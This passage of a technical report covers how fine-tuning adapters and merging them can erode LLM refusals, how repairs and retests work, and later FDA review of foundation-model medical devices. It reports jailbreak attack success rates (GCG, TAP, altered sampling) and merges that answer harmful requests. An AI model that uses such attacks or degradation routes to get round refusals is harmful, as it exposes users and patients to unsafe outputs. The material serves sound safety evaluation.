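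A company that still has its training data can also retrain the adapter with examples of refusals mixed in. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 of the original model's own refusals to the training data. In the two runs they used for comparison, this lowered the flagged rate in Korean to 6.2%, close to the original's 5.2%. But refusals of harmless English requests rose from 9.6% to about 15%, which a pharmacist might notice more than the drop in the flagged rate.

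### A safety adapter for repeated use

Companies retrain their products whenever they collect new data, and each round may damage refusals again. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, propose building the repair once for each family of models. They take a safe model, damage the refusals of a copy, and train an adapter that makes the copy behave like the original again. They keep only the layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. To repair a new product they add this adapter to it, so that a layer uses

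W_final = W + (the product's own change) + aS

S now stands for that layer's part of the safety adapter and stays fixed. The only number to learn for each layer is its strength, a, and learning it takes a few examples from the product's field.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and measured attack success on three sets of harmful requests. The average was 32.21% before fine-tuning, 39.91% after it and 28.44% after the repair, and accuracy on the tasks hardly changed (90.06% before the repair and 90.12% after it). On average, then, the repaired models were safer than the originals. The results for each model, averaged over tasks and test sets, are more mixed:

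| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |

Two of the five models ended up less safe than they began. The repaired Qwen3 model was 4 points worse than the original, so it would fail a 2-point limit. Fine-tuning had barely reduced GLM-4's safety, so its large gain lowers the average without showing that the method restores the safety that fine-tuning removes.

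A second judge's attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B were less than a tenth of the first judge's. In samples of 2,400 answers, the second judge counted 56 successful attacks (2.3%) on the original model, 80 (3.3%) after fine-tuning and 11 (0.5%) after the repair. Both judges' results show that fine-tuning did harm and that the repair helped, but they differ on whether the repaired model is safer than the original, which the retest has to determine.

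On the same model, attacks succeeded somewhat less often with SafeGene (33.8%) than with SaLoRA (36.8%), averaged over two of the test sets. SaLoRA protects chosen directions during training. Wang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and their task, sorting news stories, is very different from advising doctors.

It is also unclear how widely one safety adapter can be reused. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained pairs of adapters in eight professional fields, one of each pair with safety examples and the other without. The difference between the two is the correction that the unsafe adapter needs. The corrections for different fields pointed in almost unrelated directions, so a repair that suits a legal adapter may do little for a medical one. SafeGene can change the strength of its correction in each layer but not its direction.

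The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Arazzi and colleagues started from models with no refusal training, so the adapters had to supply all the safety. They built a network that calculates a separate correction for each adapter. It cut average attack success from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge. When adapters were trained with safety examples from the start, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time, so retraining is probably the better choice for a company that can do it.

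### Why a repaired model needs the same retest

A repair, S, changes the weights again. The developer tested W and the company tested W plus its adapter, but nobody has tested either with S added. Repairing a satellite reopens the requirements that the repair affects, and the same applies here. S can change any answer that the adapter could, so it reopens the whole list from step 1, including the tests that the product passed the first time.

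Chhabra and colleagues' own method, SPECTRA, shows how uneven a repair can be. It strengthens the direction in the model's activations that is linked to refusal, and needs no training. They tested it against several attacks, including GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to the request, and TAP, which uses another model to keep rewording it. These are the attack success rates before and after the repair:

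| Fine-tuned model | GCG | Altered sampling settings | TAP | Harmful requests from its own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

A company that retested the Llama-2 finance model only with TAP would think the repair had worked perfectly, while one that retested it only with altered sampling settings would think the repair had done nothing. Chhabra and colleagues also found mostly small side effects. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 points, although the Gemma-2 finance model lost 5 points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

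The retest should compare the repaired product with the original base model. Studies of repairs often emphasize the improvement over the damaged version. The clinical assistant's 14.5-point gain on HarmBench looks like a success by that measure.

The company also needs to test the repaired product on prompts that it didn't use to choose the repair. Suppose it tries ten settings, each of which leaves the product exactly 2 points below the base. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Picking the best of the ten on one set of prompts and confirming it on a fresh set brings the risk back to 5%. If the company keeps failing, repairing and drawing another fresh set, the risk rises with each attempt, so it should decide beforehand how many attempts it will allow.

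If no repaired adapter passes, the company may still be able to sell a narrower product. The adapter would only draft discharge letters, a clinician would check each one, and the unmodified base model would answer everything else.

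## Testing several add-ons together

A hospital that likes one adapter will probably ask for more. Suppose the clinical company now has one adapter that drafts discharge letters and another that translates medical text into Polish. Each has passed its own retest, but nobody has tested the base model with both active, which is what a Polish patient's discharge letter would require.

The separate passes don't settle how the pair behaves, because one adapter can change the activations that the other receives. Take two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, and ignore the steps between them. If one adapter changes W₁ by D₁ and the other changes W₂ by D₂, the layers together compute

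(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂D₁x + D₂W₁x + D₂D₁x

The last term, D₂D₁x, appears only when both adapters are active, so no test of either one alone can reveal it.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the model refuses when the danger score, the second coordinate, exceeds 1. Suppose both base layers pass the request (1, 2) through unchanged. The first adapter triples the first coordinate, and the second subtracts 0.4 times the first coordinate from the danger score. Alone, the first adapter leaves the score at 2 and the second lowers it to 1.6, so the model refuses in both cases. Together they lower the score to 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.8, so the model answers. Similarly, the bus and camera each resonated at 50 hertz until engineers bolted them together.

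### Switching, running together and merging

Whether this happens depends on how the company combines the adapters. With switching, the software uses one adapter for each request, and all requests share the same base weights. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* describes routing, in which a program picks the adapter, and merging as the two common ways to reuse adapters.

With switching, no request passes through two adapters, so the extra term never arises. The adapters can still affect each other through text. If the translation adapter works on a draft from the letters adapter, the draft's mistakes carry over into its output. Software often saves time by storing activations from earlier in a conversation. It has to recompute them after a switch, or the new adapter will work from the old adapter's activations.

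Running several adapters at once adds all their changes to each layer's output. Merging adds the same changes to the stored weights. Apart from rounding, both give

W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each adapter and include its scaling constant. The company has to add the products. If it added the small matrices first, (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) would also contain B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither adapter.

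| Arrangement | What the adapters share | What their separate tests still cover |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | The base's weights, the computer's memory and the text of the conversation | Answers to requests like those in each adapter's own tests |
| Running several at once | All of that, plus the activations in every layer | Requests for which the software leaves only one adapter on |
| Merging | All of that, plus the stored weights | No answers |

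Separate output modules on a frozen base avoid the problem, since none of them changes the activations that the others read.

### Counting the combinations

Twenty adapters form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 non-empty sets. If a retest takes an hour on one machine, testing the pairs takes 8 days, the triples almost seven weeks and all the non-empty sets about 120 years. These figures assume each adapter is either on or off. If each can be off or on at one of three strengths, there are 4²⁰ − 1 settings to test, or about 1.1 trillion.

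Pairwise testing covers the 190 pairs and assumes that a larger set is safe if every pair in it is. It would catch the failure in the two-layer example, but it can miss losses that build up gradually. Suppose a request has a danger score of 2 and each of three adapters lowers it by 0.4. Any one adapter leaves 1.6 and any two leave 1.2, so all the individual and pair tests pass. All three together leave 0.8, and the model answers the request instead of refusing it.

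Something similar can happen to a real model's abilities. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined a chat version of Llama-3-8B with models trained for maths and code. With task arithmetic, which adds a fraction of each model's weight change, the chat and maths pair solved 54.6% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding the code model cut that to 13.1%. They don't report results for the maths and code pair, so testing every pair might have given some warning. The drop also depended on the merging method. With three other methods, adding the code model lowered the score by less than 7 points or raised it slightly.

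Software engineers also use "pairwise testing" for a technique that needs fewer tests, in which a small set of configurations includes every pair of settings at least once. For 20 on-off options, eight configurations are enough. The technique works well for faults that appear whenever two particular settings are combined, but poorly for adapters, because most of the eight tests would run about half the adapters at once. Testers couldn't tell which pair caused a failure, and one adapter could hide the damage done by another.

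Testing many pairs also produces many wrong verdicts. Under the clinical company's plan, a product that has lost the full 2 points of refusals has a 5% chance of passing, and one that has lost nothing has a 20% chance of failing. If 20 of the 190 pairs have lost 2 points and the rest have lost nothing, the company should expect to approve one bad pair and reject 34 good ones.

Approving a short list of fixed combinations is usually more practical. Each entry names the adapters, their versions and their strengths, and the software loads only listed combinations. A company that sells five combinations needs five full retests, however many adapters it owns. Aircraft makers do much the same when they seek acceptance for the set of applications they will install. A twenty-first adapter would double the number of possible sets, but the list grows only if someone wants to sell a new combination.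 Hospitals lose some flexibility, and every entry needs approval again when the base model changes.

### Checking adapters before a merge

Some adapters are unfit to merge regardless of how they interact with others. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two quick checks for public adapters. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must exactly match the one in use, and the adapter's total weight change must exceed a minimum size, which the paper sets at 1.0.

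Two candidates for Llama-3.1-8B failed. One, offered as a coding adapter, had a total change of 0.02 and did almost nothing. The other was described on its public page as compatible with Llama-3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama-3. Two of the four candidates for version 0.3 of a Mistral model were actually for versions 0.1 and 0.2.

Aharon and colleagues then drew 80 adapters at random from search results for the two base models, and only six passed. Many of the others may work well on the base they were made for, so the result mostly shows how easily a buyer can pick the wrong file.

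The Llama-3 adapter, which was made for the wrong base, did far more damage than the empty one. Adding it to a merge of four sound adapters cut the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the empty one lowered the score by 0.3 points. Comparing outputs on ten short prompts didn't reveal the problem with the Llama-3 adapter, because its effect looked no more unusual than that of a legitimate one.

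Passing both checks doesn't make a merge harmless either. The four sound adapters covered maths, code, general language and medicine. Aharon and colleagues merged them at several strengths and also tested HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks:

| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four adapters at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Four adapters at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
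| Four adapters at three-tenths strength | 67.5% | 59.8% |

The full-strength merge lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points (before rounding) and the HumanEval score by 18.3. Half strength avoided the maths loss, but the coding score was still 6.7 points lower, a gap that chance could explain with so few tasks. Three-tenths strength gave a better coding score than half strength but a worse maths score, so no single setting was best for both.

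Adding up the changes measured in separate tests, much as satellite engineers budget power, predicts the maths loss for one merge but not for another. Alone, the maths adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points, the general-language adapter by 5.3 and the code adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the merge of all four lost. For the two sound Mistral adapters, the same sum predicts a loss of 10.4 points, but the actual loss was 5.1. A company can use these sums to choose which merges to try first, but it still has to test the merged adapters.

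All these scores measure capability, not safety. Aharon and colleagues did not test the merged models on harmful requests, and they warn that an adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful.

### What merging does to refusals

In 2024, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues argued that one badly aligned model can spoil a merge. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this depends heavily on the merging method. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench for two merges of a chat model with a code model, none of them built to cause harm:

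| Version | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | Llama-2, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 21.5% | 28.3% |
| Code model alone | 61.3% | 15.5% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Merged by Breadcrumbs | 39.5% | 37.8% |
| Merged by TIES | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Merged by Model Stock | 17.3% | Stopped following instructions |
| Merged by LED-Merging | 14.8% | 14.8% |

The Llama-3 code model complied with most harmful requests. Three of the five merging methods produced a model with part of that weakness, while the other two produced a model slightly safer than the chat model.

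The Llama-2 column is more worrying for anyone who tests add-ons one at a time. Neither member was especially unsafe, yet three methods produced a model that complied with harmful requests more often than either. HarmBench has about 400 requests, so the rise from 28.3% to 37% is unlikely to be chance. On a second set of harmful requests, task arithmetic raised the rate only from 32.4% to 35.6%, which could easily be noise.

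LED-Merging, Ma and colleagues' own method, finds the weights that matter most to each model and discards changes where those weights overlap. It was the safest method in this comparison, but it reduced performance elsewhere. The Llama-3 chat and maths models each solved about 80% of GSM8K alone, while their LED merge solved 50%.

*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merged models can produce degenerate text even when their overall scores improve, so someone should read a sample of their answers.

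Those experiments merged whole models, but Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five LoRA adapters, one of them trained for safety, on Qwen 3.5 models. With the 4-billion-weight model, simple averaging never gave a HarmBench refusal rate above 25.5%. TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts over the direction of the rest, reached 68.5%. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained all five adapters for five times as long as usual, the refusal rate fell from 25.5% to 6.0% with averaging but rose from 53.5% to 64.0% with TIES. They give no refusal rate for the safety adapter alone, so it isn't clear how much of its effect even the best merge kept.

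Another of their methods adds an adapter only if it improves the merged model's accuracy. With this method, the refusal rate never passed 23%, and Kozodoi and colleagues think the method may have left out the safety adapter. A company that chooses its combinations by accuracy could also leave out a safety adapter without noticing.

Merging can damage one safety skill while preserving another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and another to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two in four ways. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, compared with 88% for the refusal model alone. Grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, which is worse than guessing, but a company that retested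 only refusals would have missed this and approved all four merged models.

The two weight changes barely overlapped, with a similarity of 0.011 out of 1, so a contract requiring add-ons to change the model in different directions wouldn't have prevented this. Choudhary and colleagues mainly blame size, because the refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as the grading training. But size can't be the whole explanation, because when they cut the refusal training to the same number of examples, three of the four methods still left grading accuracy at 10.5% or less. The fourth raised it to 20%, but the refusal rate dropped to 29%.

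Some merges improve safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports substantial safety gains from merging an alignment update into medical and finance models, with little or no loss of specialist skill.

Dangerous knowledge may be more stable than behaviour when models are merged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with the raw models they came from. Scores on a test of toxic text got worse as the raw model's share grew, but scores on hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper also argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the raw model, but the merging arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. The Llama-2 results show that a merged model can behave worse than both of the models it combines.

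*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that merging models that each refuse harmful requests can produce a model that answers them. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists keeping safety guardrails intact in merged medical models as an open challenge.

### When to switch, merge or refuse

The clinical company could decide on each proposed combination as follows:

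1. Switch if each request needs only one adapter. The separate retests then cover most of the evidence, and the company adds tests of the program that picks the adapter and of conversations that move from one adapter to another.
2. If a task needs two skills, try the adapters in sequence. The letters adapter can write in English and the translation adapter can then translate the letter. The company tests the whole chain, including whether doses survive translation.
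3. Merge, or run adapters together, only if the sequence doesn't work well enough. Every adapter must match the exact base version, and the combination must pass the full retest at the strengths the company will use. The company then adds that combination, and no other, to its approved list.
4. Refuse the combination if an adapter names a different base, if the company can't run the full retest, or if the combination fails it. Passes for the separate adapters, or for every pair, don't override a failure.

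As with a repair, the third step should compare each new merge with the original base model. If the company compared each merge with the previous one and allowed a loss of 2 points each time, the model could lose 8 points over four rounds without failing a test.

The company should also ask whether it needs the merge. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) tested methods that use examples to decide how much each adapter contributes to the merge. The merged models beat the base model but had little advantage over one new adapter trained on the same examples. Merging adapters filled with random values worked about as well as merging real ones, although highly relevant adapters could help. If the company has enough Polish discharge letters to tune a merge, it could train one adapter on them instead and run the retest for a single add-on.

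## Submitting a base model with add-ons to the US medical device regulator

A combination that passes the clinical company's own tests still has to satisfy a regulator. In the United States, software with a medical purpose can be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it. The FDA has cleared products that Aidoc, an Israeli company, fine-tuned from a base model. Aidoc's software searches CT scans for urgent problems and alerts hospital staff.

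### The 510(k) route

Aidoc used a route called the 510(k), after the section of US law that sets it out. A company argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, the company can sell the device without the fuller review that high-risk devices need.

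The 510(k) route allows chains of comparisons, unlike ECSS's rules on qualifying by similarity. Aidoc's products form one such chain. In May 2025 the FDA cleared K251406, which flags suspected aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), based on a comparison with an earlier Aidoc product for the same condition. K251406 then became the predicate (the device used for comparison) for two products that look for other conditions.

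New test data keep such a chain from drifting too far. According to the FDA (2025) file on K251406, Aidoc ran the software on 509 scans from five US sites and compared the results with the judgement of three senior radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of scans with a dissection that the software flagged, was 92.7%. Specificity, the share of scans without a dissection that it did not flag, was 92.8%. Aidoc had to show that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each figure was above 80%, and it did.

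Aidoc also reported that only 24.7% of alerts would be correct. About 90% were correct in the test set, so the company must have adjusted for how rare dissections are in practice. The lower figure fits a hospital where about one scan in 40 shows a dissection. Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the condition is that rare.

### Eleven findings in one product

On 7 January 2026, the FDA cleared Aidoc's software (K252970), which checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 problems. In the FDA (2026) file, Aidoc says that both this product and its predicate have modules "fine tuned from a locked foundation model". A locked model's weights don't change after its evaluation, so the software doesn't keep learning from a hospital's scans.

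Aidoc tested the algorithm on 280 cases for each of the eleven findings, and about half of each set had the finding. The 3,080 cases came from 1,769 scans at six US sites, so many scans must have been used for more than one finding. Three senior radiologists again decided the right answers. The cases came from different hospitals or periods than the training data, and Aidoc kept them out of the algorithm's development.

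The main goal was an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.95 for every finding. The software gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. The curve plots sensitivity, the share of real cases caught, against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random scan with the problem scores higher than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For small bowel obstruction, there were 154 scans with the problem and 126 without, which makes 19,404 pairs. An AUC of 0.974 means the software ranked about 500 of those pairs the wrong way round.

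| Finding | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 0.992 (0.985–0.997) | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 (0.986–1.000) | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Poor blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall | 0.988 (0.975–0.997) | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Obstructive kidney stone | 0.986 (0.973–0.995) | 94.0% | 96.9% |
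| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 (0.952–0.991) | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 (0.991–1.000) | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 (0.999–1.000) | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 (0.995–1.000) | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 (0.976–0.998) | 96.5% | 96.4% |

Every finding met the goal. Small bowel obstruction met it by the smallest margin, with the lower end of its interval at 0.952. Reporting only the average AUC of 0.992 would have hidden this.

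The separate results don't show how often the product raises a false alert of any kind, which is what a radiologist would notice. If errors on different findings are independent, the specificities in the table imply at least one false alert on about 24% of scans that show none of the 11 problems. The rate could be as low as 4.3% if the errors all fall on the same scans, or as high as 26.6% if they never overlap. Aidoc's summary doesn't report the actual rate. The scans without a given problem often showed other illnesses, so the rate on a hospital's everyday scans may well differ.

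Aidoc also tested four alternative thresholds for each finding. With all 11 findings set to their most sensitive threshold, the same calculation gives a false alert on about 56% of such scans.

False alerts and missed cases do limited harm here because the software never removes a scan from the radiologists' queue or moves it down, and staff still read every scan in full. If the software misses a case of appendicitis, the patient is in roughly the same position as without it. This is close to the "do no harm" standard for secondary payloads, although each false alert can still make another patient wait while a radiologist checks it.

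The new product was also slower, taking 45 seconds on average to send an alert, against 10.7 for the predicate. That time covers fetching the scan, removing the patient's identity, uploading it to the cloud, analysing it and sending the alert. Aidoc doesn't explain the difference. It calls the two times comparable because both products alert staff within the "range of several minutes" that makes early warning useful. The predicate had itself been compared with a product that took 38 seconds, so the new product is slower than both. Aidoc set numerical goals for accuracy in advance, but the summary gives no such limit for the delay, so it would be hard for a product to fail the comparison on speed.

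### Four more findings

The second product, K253578, looks for four more problems. The FDA cleared it on 26 March 2026, the date on its clearance letter. Aidoc had prepared the attached summary on 12 February. The summary's page headers give the number as K253878, apparently a misprint.

Aidoc again used 280 cases per finding, this time from 772 different scans at six sites:

| Finding | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
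|---|---|---|---|
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.989 (0.978–0.997) | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Fluid around the heart (pericardial effusion) | 0.991 (0.980–0.998) | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Large aortic aneurysm | 0.995 (0.989–0.999) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Shoulder fracture or dislocation | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The goal as written was slightly stricter, because the low end of each interval had to exceed 0.95. All 11 findings in the January product would also have met it. Alerts took 49.9 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate, which was again K251406.

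Aidoc submitted the four findings as a separate product, and neither summary describes a test of both products on the same scans. If a hospital used both, and errors were again independent, the share of problem-free scans with a false alert would rise from about 24% to 32%, an increase that the second product's own results would not show.

### What the base saved

Aidoc mainly reused the argument for equivalence. Each new product has the same purpose as the predicate, the same kind of algorithm, the same place in the hospital's workflow and the same type of cloud server. Aidoc lists the foundation model as another similarity but doesn't use it as evidence that any new finding works. All 15 findings had their own test cases, and neither summary reports a separate evaluation of the foundation model.

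The base probably saved more work in development than in testing. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, explains in *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (software as a medical device) that developers can fine-tune foundation models for new tasks with much less labelled data and in less time. Aidoc gives no figures for how much development work it saved. Reusing scans across findings also reduced the number it had to collect, by about 43% for the first product and 31% for the second, but a company could reuse scans without a shared base.

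The public files don't establish that the three products share one base. Aidoc refers to "a locked foundation model" without a name, version or checksum. The predicate's summary doesn't mention a foundation model and calls the algorithm an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". That fits Innolitics' view that foundation models are more common in cleared devices than the FDA's database suggests, because makers describe new designs in older terms to make comparison with a predicate easier. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more in the full submissions, but someone with only the public files couldn't check whether the base had changed.

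Aidoc also doesn't explain how its modules attach to the base model. They might be separate output modules on a frozen base, which can't affect each other's results, or fine-tuning might have changed layers that all the findings use. This is less urgent because each finding was tested on the finished product, so the results include any interference between them. It would matter if Aidoc wanted to add a twelfth finding without retesting the first 11.

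The products did inherit a mistake. All three summaries conclude that the devices help with suspected "incidental pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung), but none of the devices looks for that condition. Someone evidently copied the sentence from an earlier filing. The error is harmless here, but a wrong claim about a base model could spread from one submission to the next in the same way.

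### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Unlike Aidoc's products, which only raise flags, the clinical assistant writes text, and the FDA is still working out how to evaluate devices that do. The agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and asked for comments by 19 October. It stressed that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

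The FDA's current thinking on inheritance is fairly clear, though. It would evaluate the "final user-facing device" as the company means to deploy it, and "not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The clinical company would have to test the base, adapter, prompt and filters together.

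The evaluation would loosely follow the way medicine assesses doctors. It would start with benchmarking, a large set of tests outside the clinic, much like an exam. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that these tests could cover. Several match the clinical company's retest plan:

- doses that depend on a patient's weight or kidney function
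- attempts to talk the device into tasks outside its purpose, with excessive refusal also counted as a failure
- repeated runs, reworded questions and long conversations
- results for different groups of patients, dialects and levels of literacy

Clinical confirmation would follow. The least demanding form uses records of real patients. In "shadow deployment", the device runs during normal care but staff don't see its answers. The manufacturer could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA doesn't expect to need one for every device.

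The FDA would decide how much evidence it wants based on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong answer could be, so it could treat the clinical assistant's two functions quite differently. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from another law firm, notes that some tools for clinical documentation may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices, so the letter-drafting function might not need clearance at all. An answer about how much sedative to give is much closer to directing care. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that, because the FDA looks at what the answer leads people to do.

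### Foundation model master files

A company that licenses a base model may not know what data its developer used or where the model tends to fail. The FDA suggests extending its existing master file programme to fill this gap. A model's developer could voluntarily submit a file of confidential information to the agency, and a device company could refer to that file in its own submission with the developer's permission. The FDA's reviewers would read the file, but the device company wouldn't need to see it.

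In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to medicine capsules. A capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug companies that buy its capsules, but the FDA needs that information to assess a drug that uses them.

The file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on healthcare tests, safety measures and commitments about updates. Hall Render points out that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The file would be most useful to the clinical company for facts about origin, and any refusal rate in it would serve mainly as a baseline.

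A master file has no equivalent of the guide that chip makers give to smart-card developers. If the base model's developer recorded in the master file that the model confuses similar drug names in long documents, the clinical company might never learn this and would depend on an FDA reviewer to notice that its product reads long documents. The company should therefore also ask the developer for a statement of evidence.

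Developers may also decline to file. The FDA acknowledges that they have a "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer win medical customers. That seems plausible for a developer with dozens of such customers, because it could answer the FDA's questions once instead of through each customer. It seems less plausible for a developer that earns little from medicine.

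### When an outside developer updates the base

Aidoc's locked algorithms avoid a problem with hosted base models, which their developers can change after the FDA has cleared a product built on them. The FDA asks how device companies should detect and respond to such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options under consideration, which range from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

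The FDA already allows predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes certain future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Hall Render doubts that companies can describe changes to generative AI fully enough in advance. A company building a clinical add-on can't describe an update that the base model's developer hasn't designed yet. It could still commit to rerunning the original benchmarks on the new version and keeping the old pass marks. To do that, it would need version pinning in its contract with the developer.

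Without pinning, the company can only look for changes after they happen. Innolitics proposed nightly tests to the FDA in 2024 to do this. Suppose the company sends 300 fresh requests each night, the assistant normally fails on 1% of them, and seven or more failures trigger an alarm. There would be a false alarm about once a month. If an update doubled the failure rate to 2%, the alarm would go off on about four nights in ten, so the company would probably notice within a few days, during which doctors would be using the worse version.

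The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells the kind of monitoring software that such a rule would require, argues strongly for this, partly because a study before launch covers only one version of a model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The exchange might be reasonable for discharge letters that a clinician checks, but it is harder to defend for dose advice, because any errors the monitoring found could already have harmed patients.

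### Comments from industry and hospitals

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group whose members include both device makers and developers of foundation models. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports judging risk by a device's independence and the consequences of its errors, but wants the scheme refined. It asks the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device from the framework. It also warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful tools or discourage investment.

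Healthcare providers are more concerned about who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for a device's safety and performance, since its makers are best placed to evaluate it. If the base and adapter come from different companies, either company could be responsible. The FDA's paper points to the company that sells the finished device, which may know the least about the base.

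### From flags to free text

The Aidoc clearances are good evidence that the FDA will accept products fine-tuned from a base model if their maker tests each function. They are weaker evidence for a product that generates text. Each Aidoc module answers a yes-or-no question about an adult's CT scan, within a stated range of slice thickness, and three radiologists can settle the right answer, so the FDA can learn a good deal about one finding from 280 cases. A discharge letter can be acceptable or wrong in many different ways. The FDA doubts that companies can test a representative sample when there are so many possible inputs and outputs. One idea in its paper is to compare the device's answers with those of a panel of clinicians, or of a typical clinician.

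The clearances also don't cover the properties that fine-tuning seems most likely to damage, such as refusing harmful requests. Aidoc's software outputs only flags and preview images, so it can't explain how to make a drug, and the FDA had no refusals to assess. The FDA's decisions therefore set no precedent on whether a base model's refusal rate stays the same after an adapter is added.

A language model can already get 510(k) clearance if its maker limits what it decides. The FDA cleared one such product, UpDoc's K253281, on 23 December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. The clinical company could limit part of its assistant in a similar way. The model would read the patient's record and choose from a fixed list of alerts, such as a dose above the hospital's maximum or a missing allergy. Each alert could then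 have its own test cases, as Aidoc's findings did. A clinician would still need to read every letter.

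## Deciding who answers for a modified model under EU law

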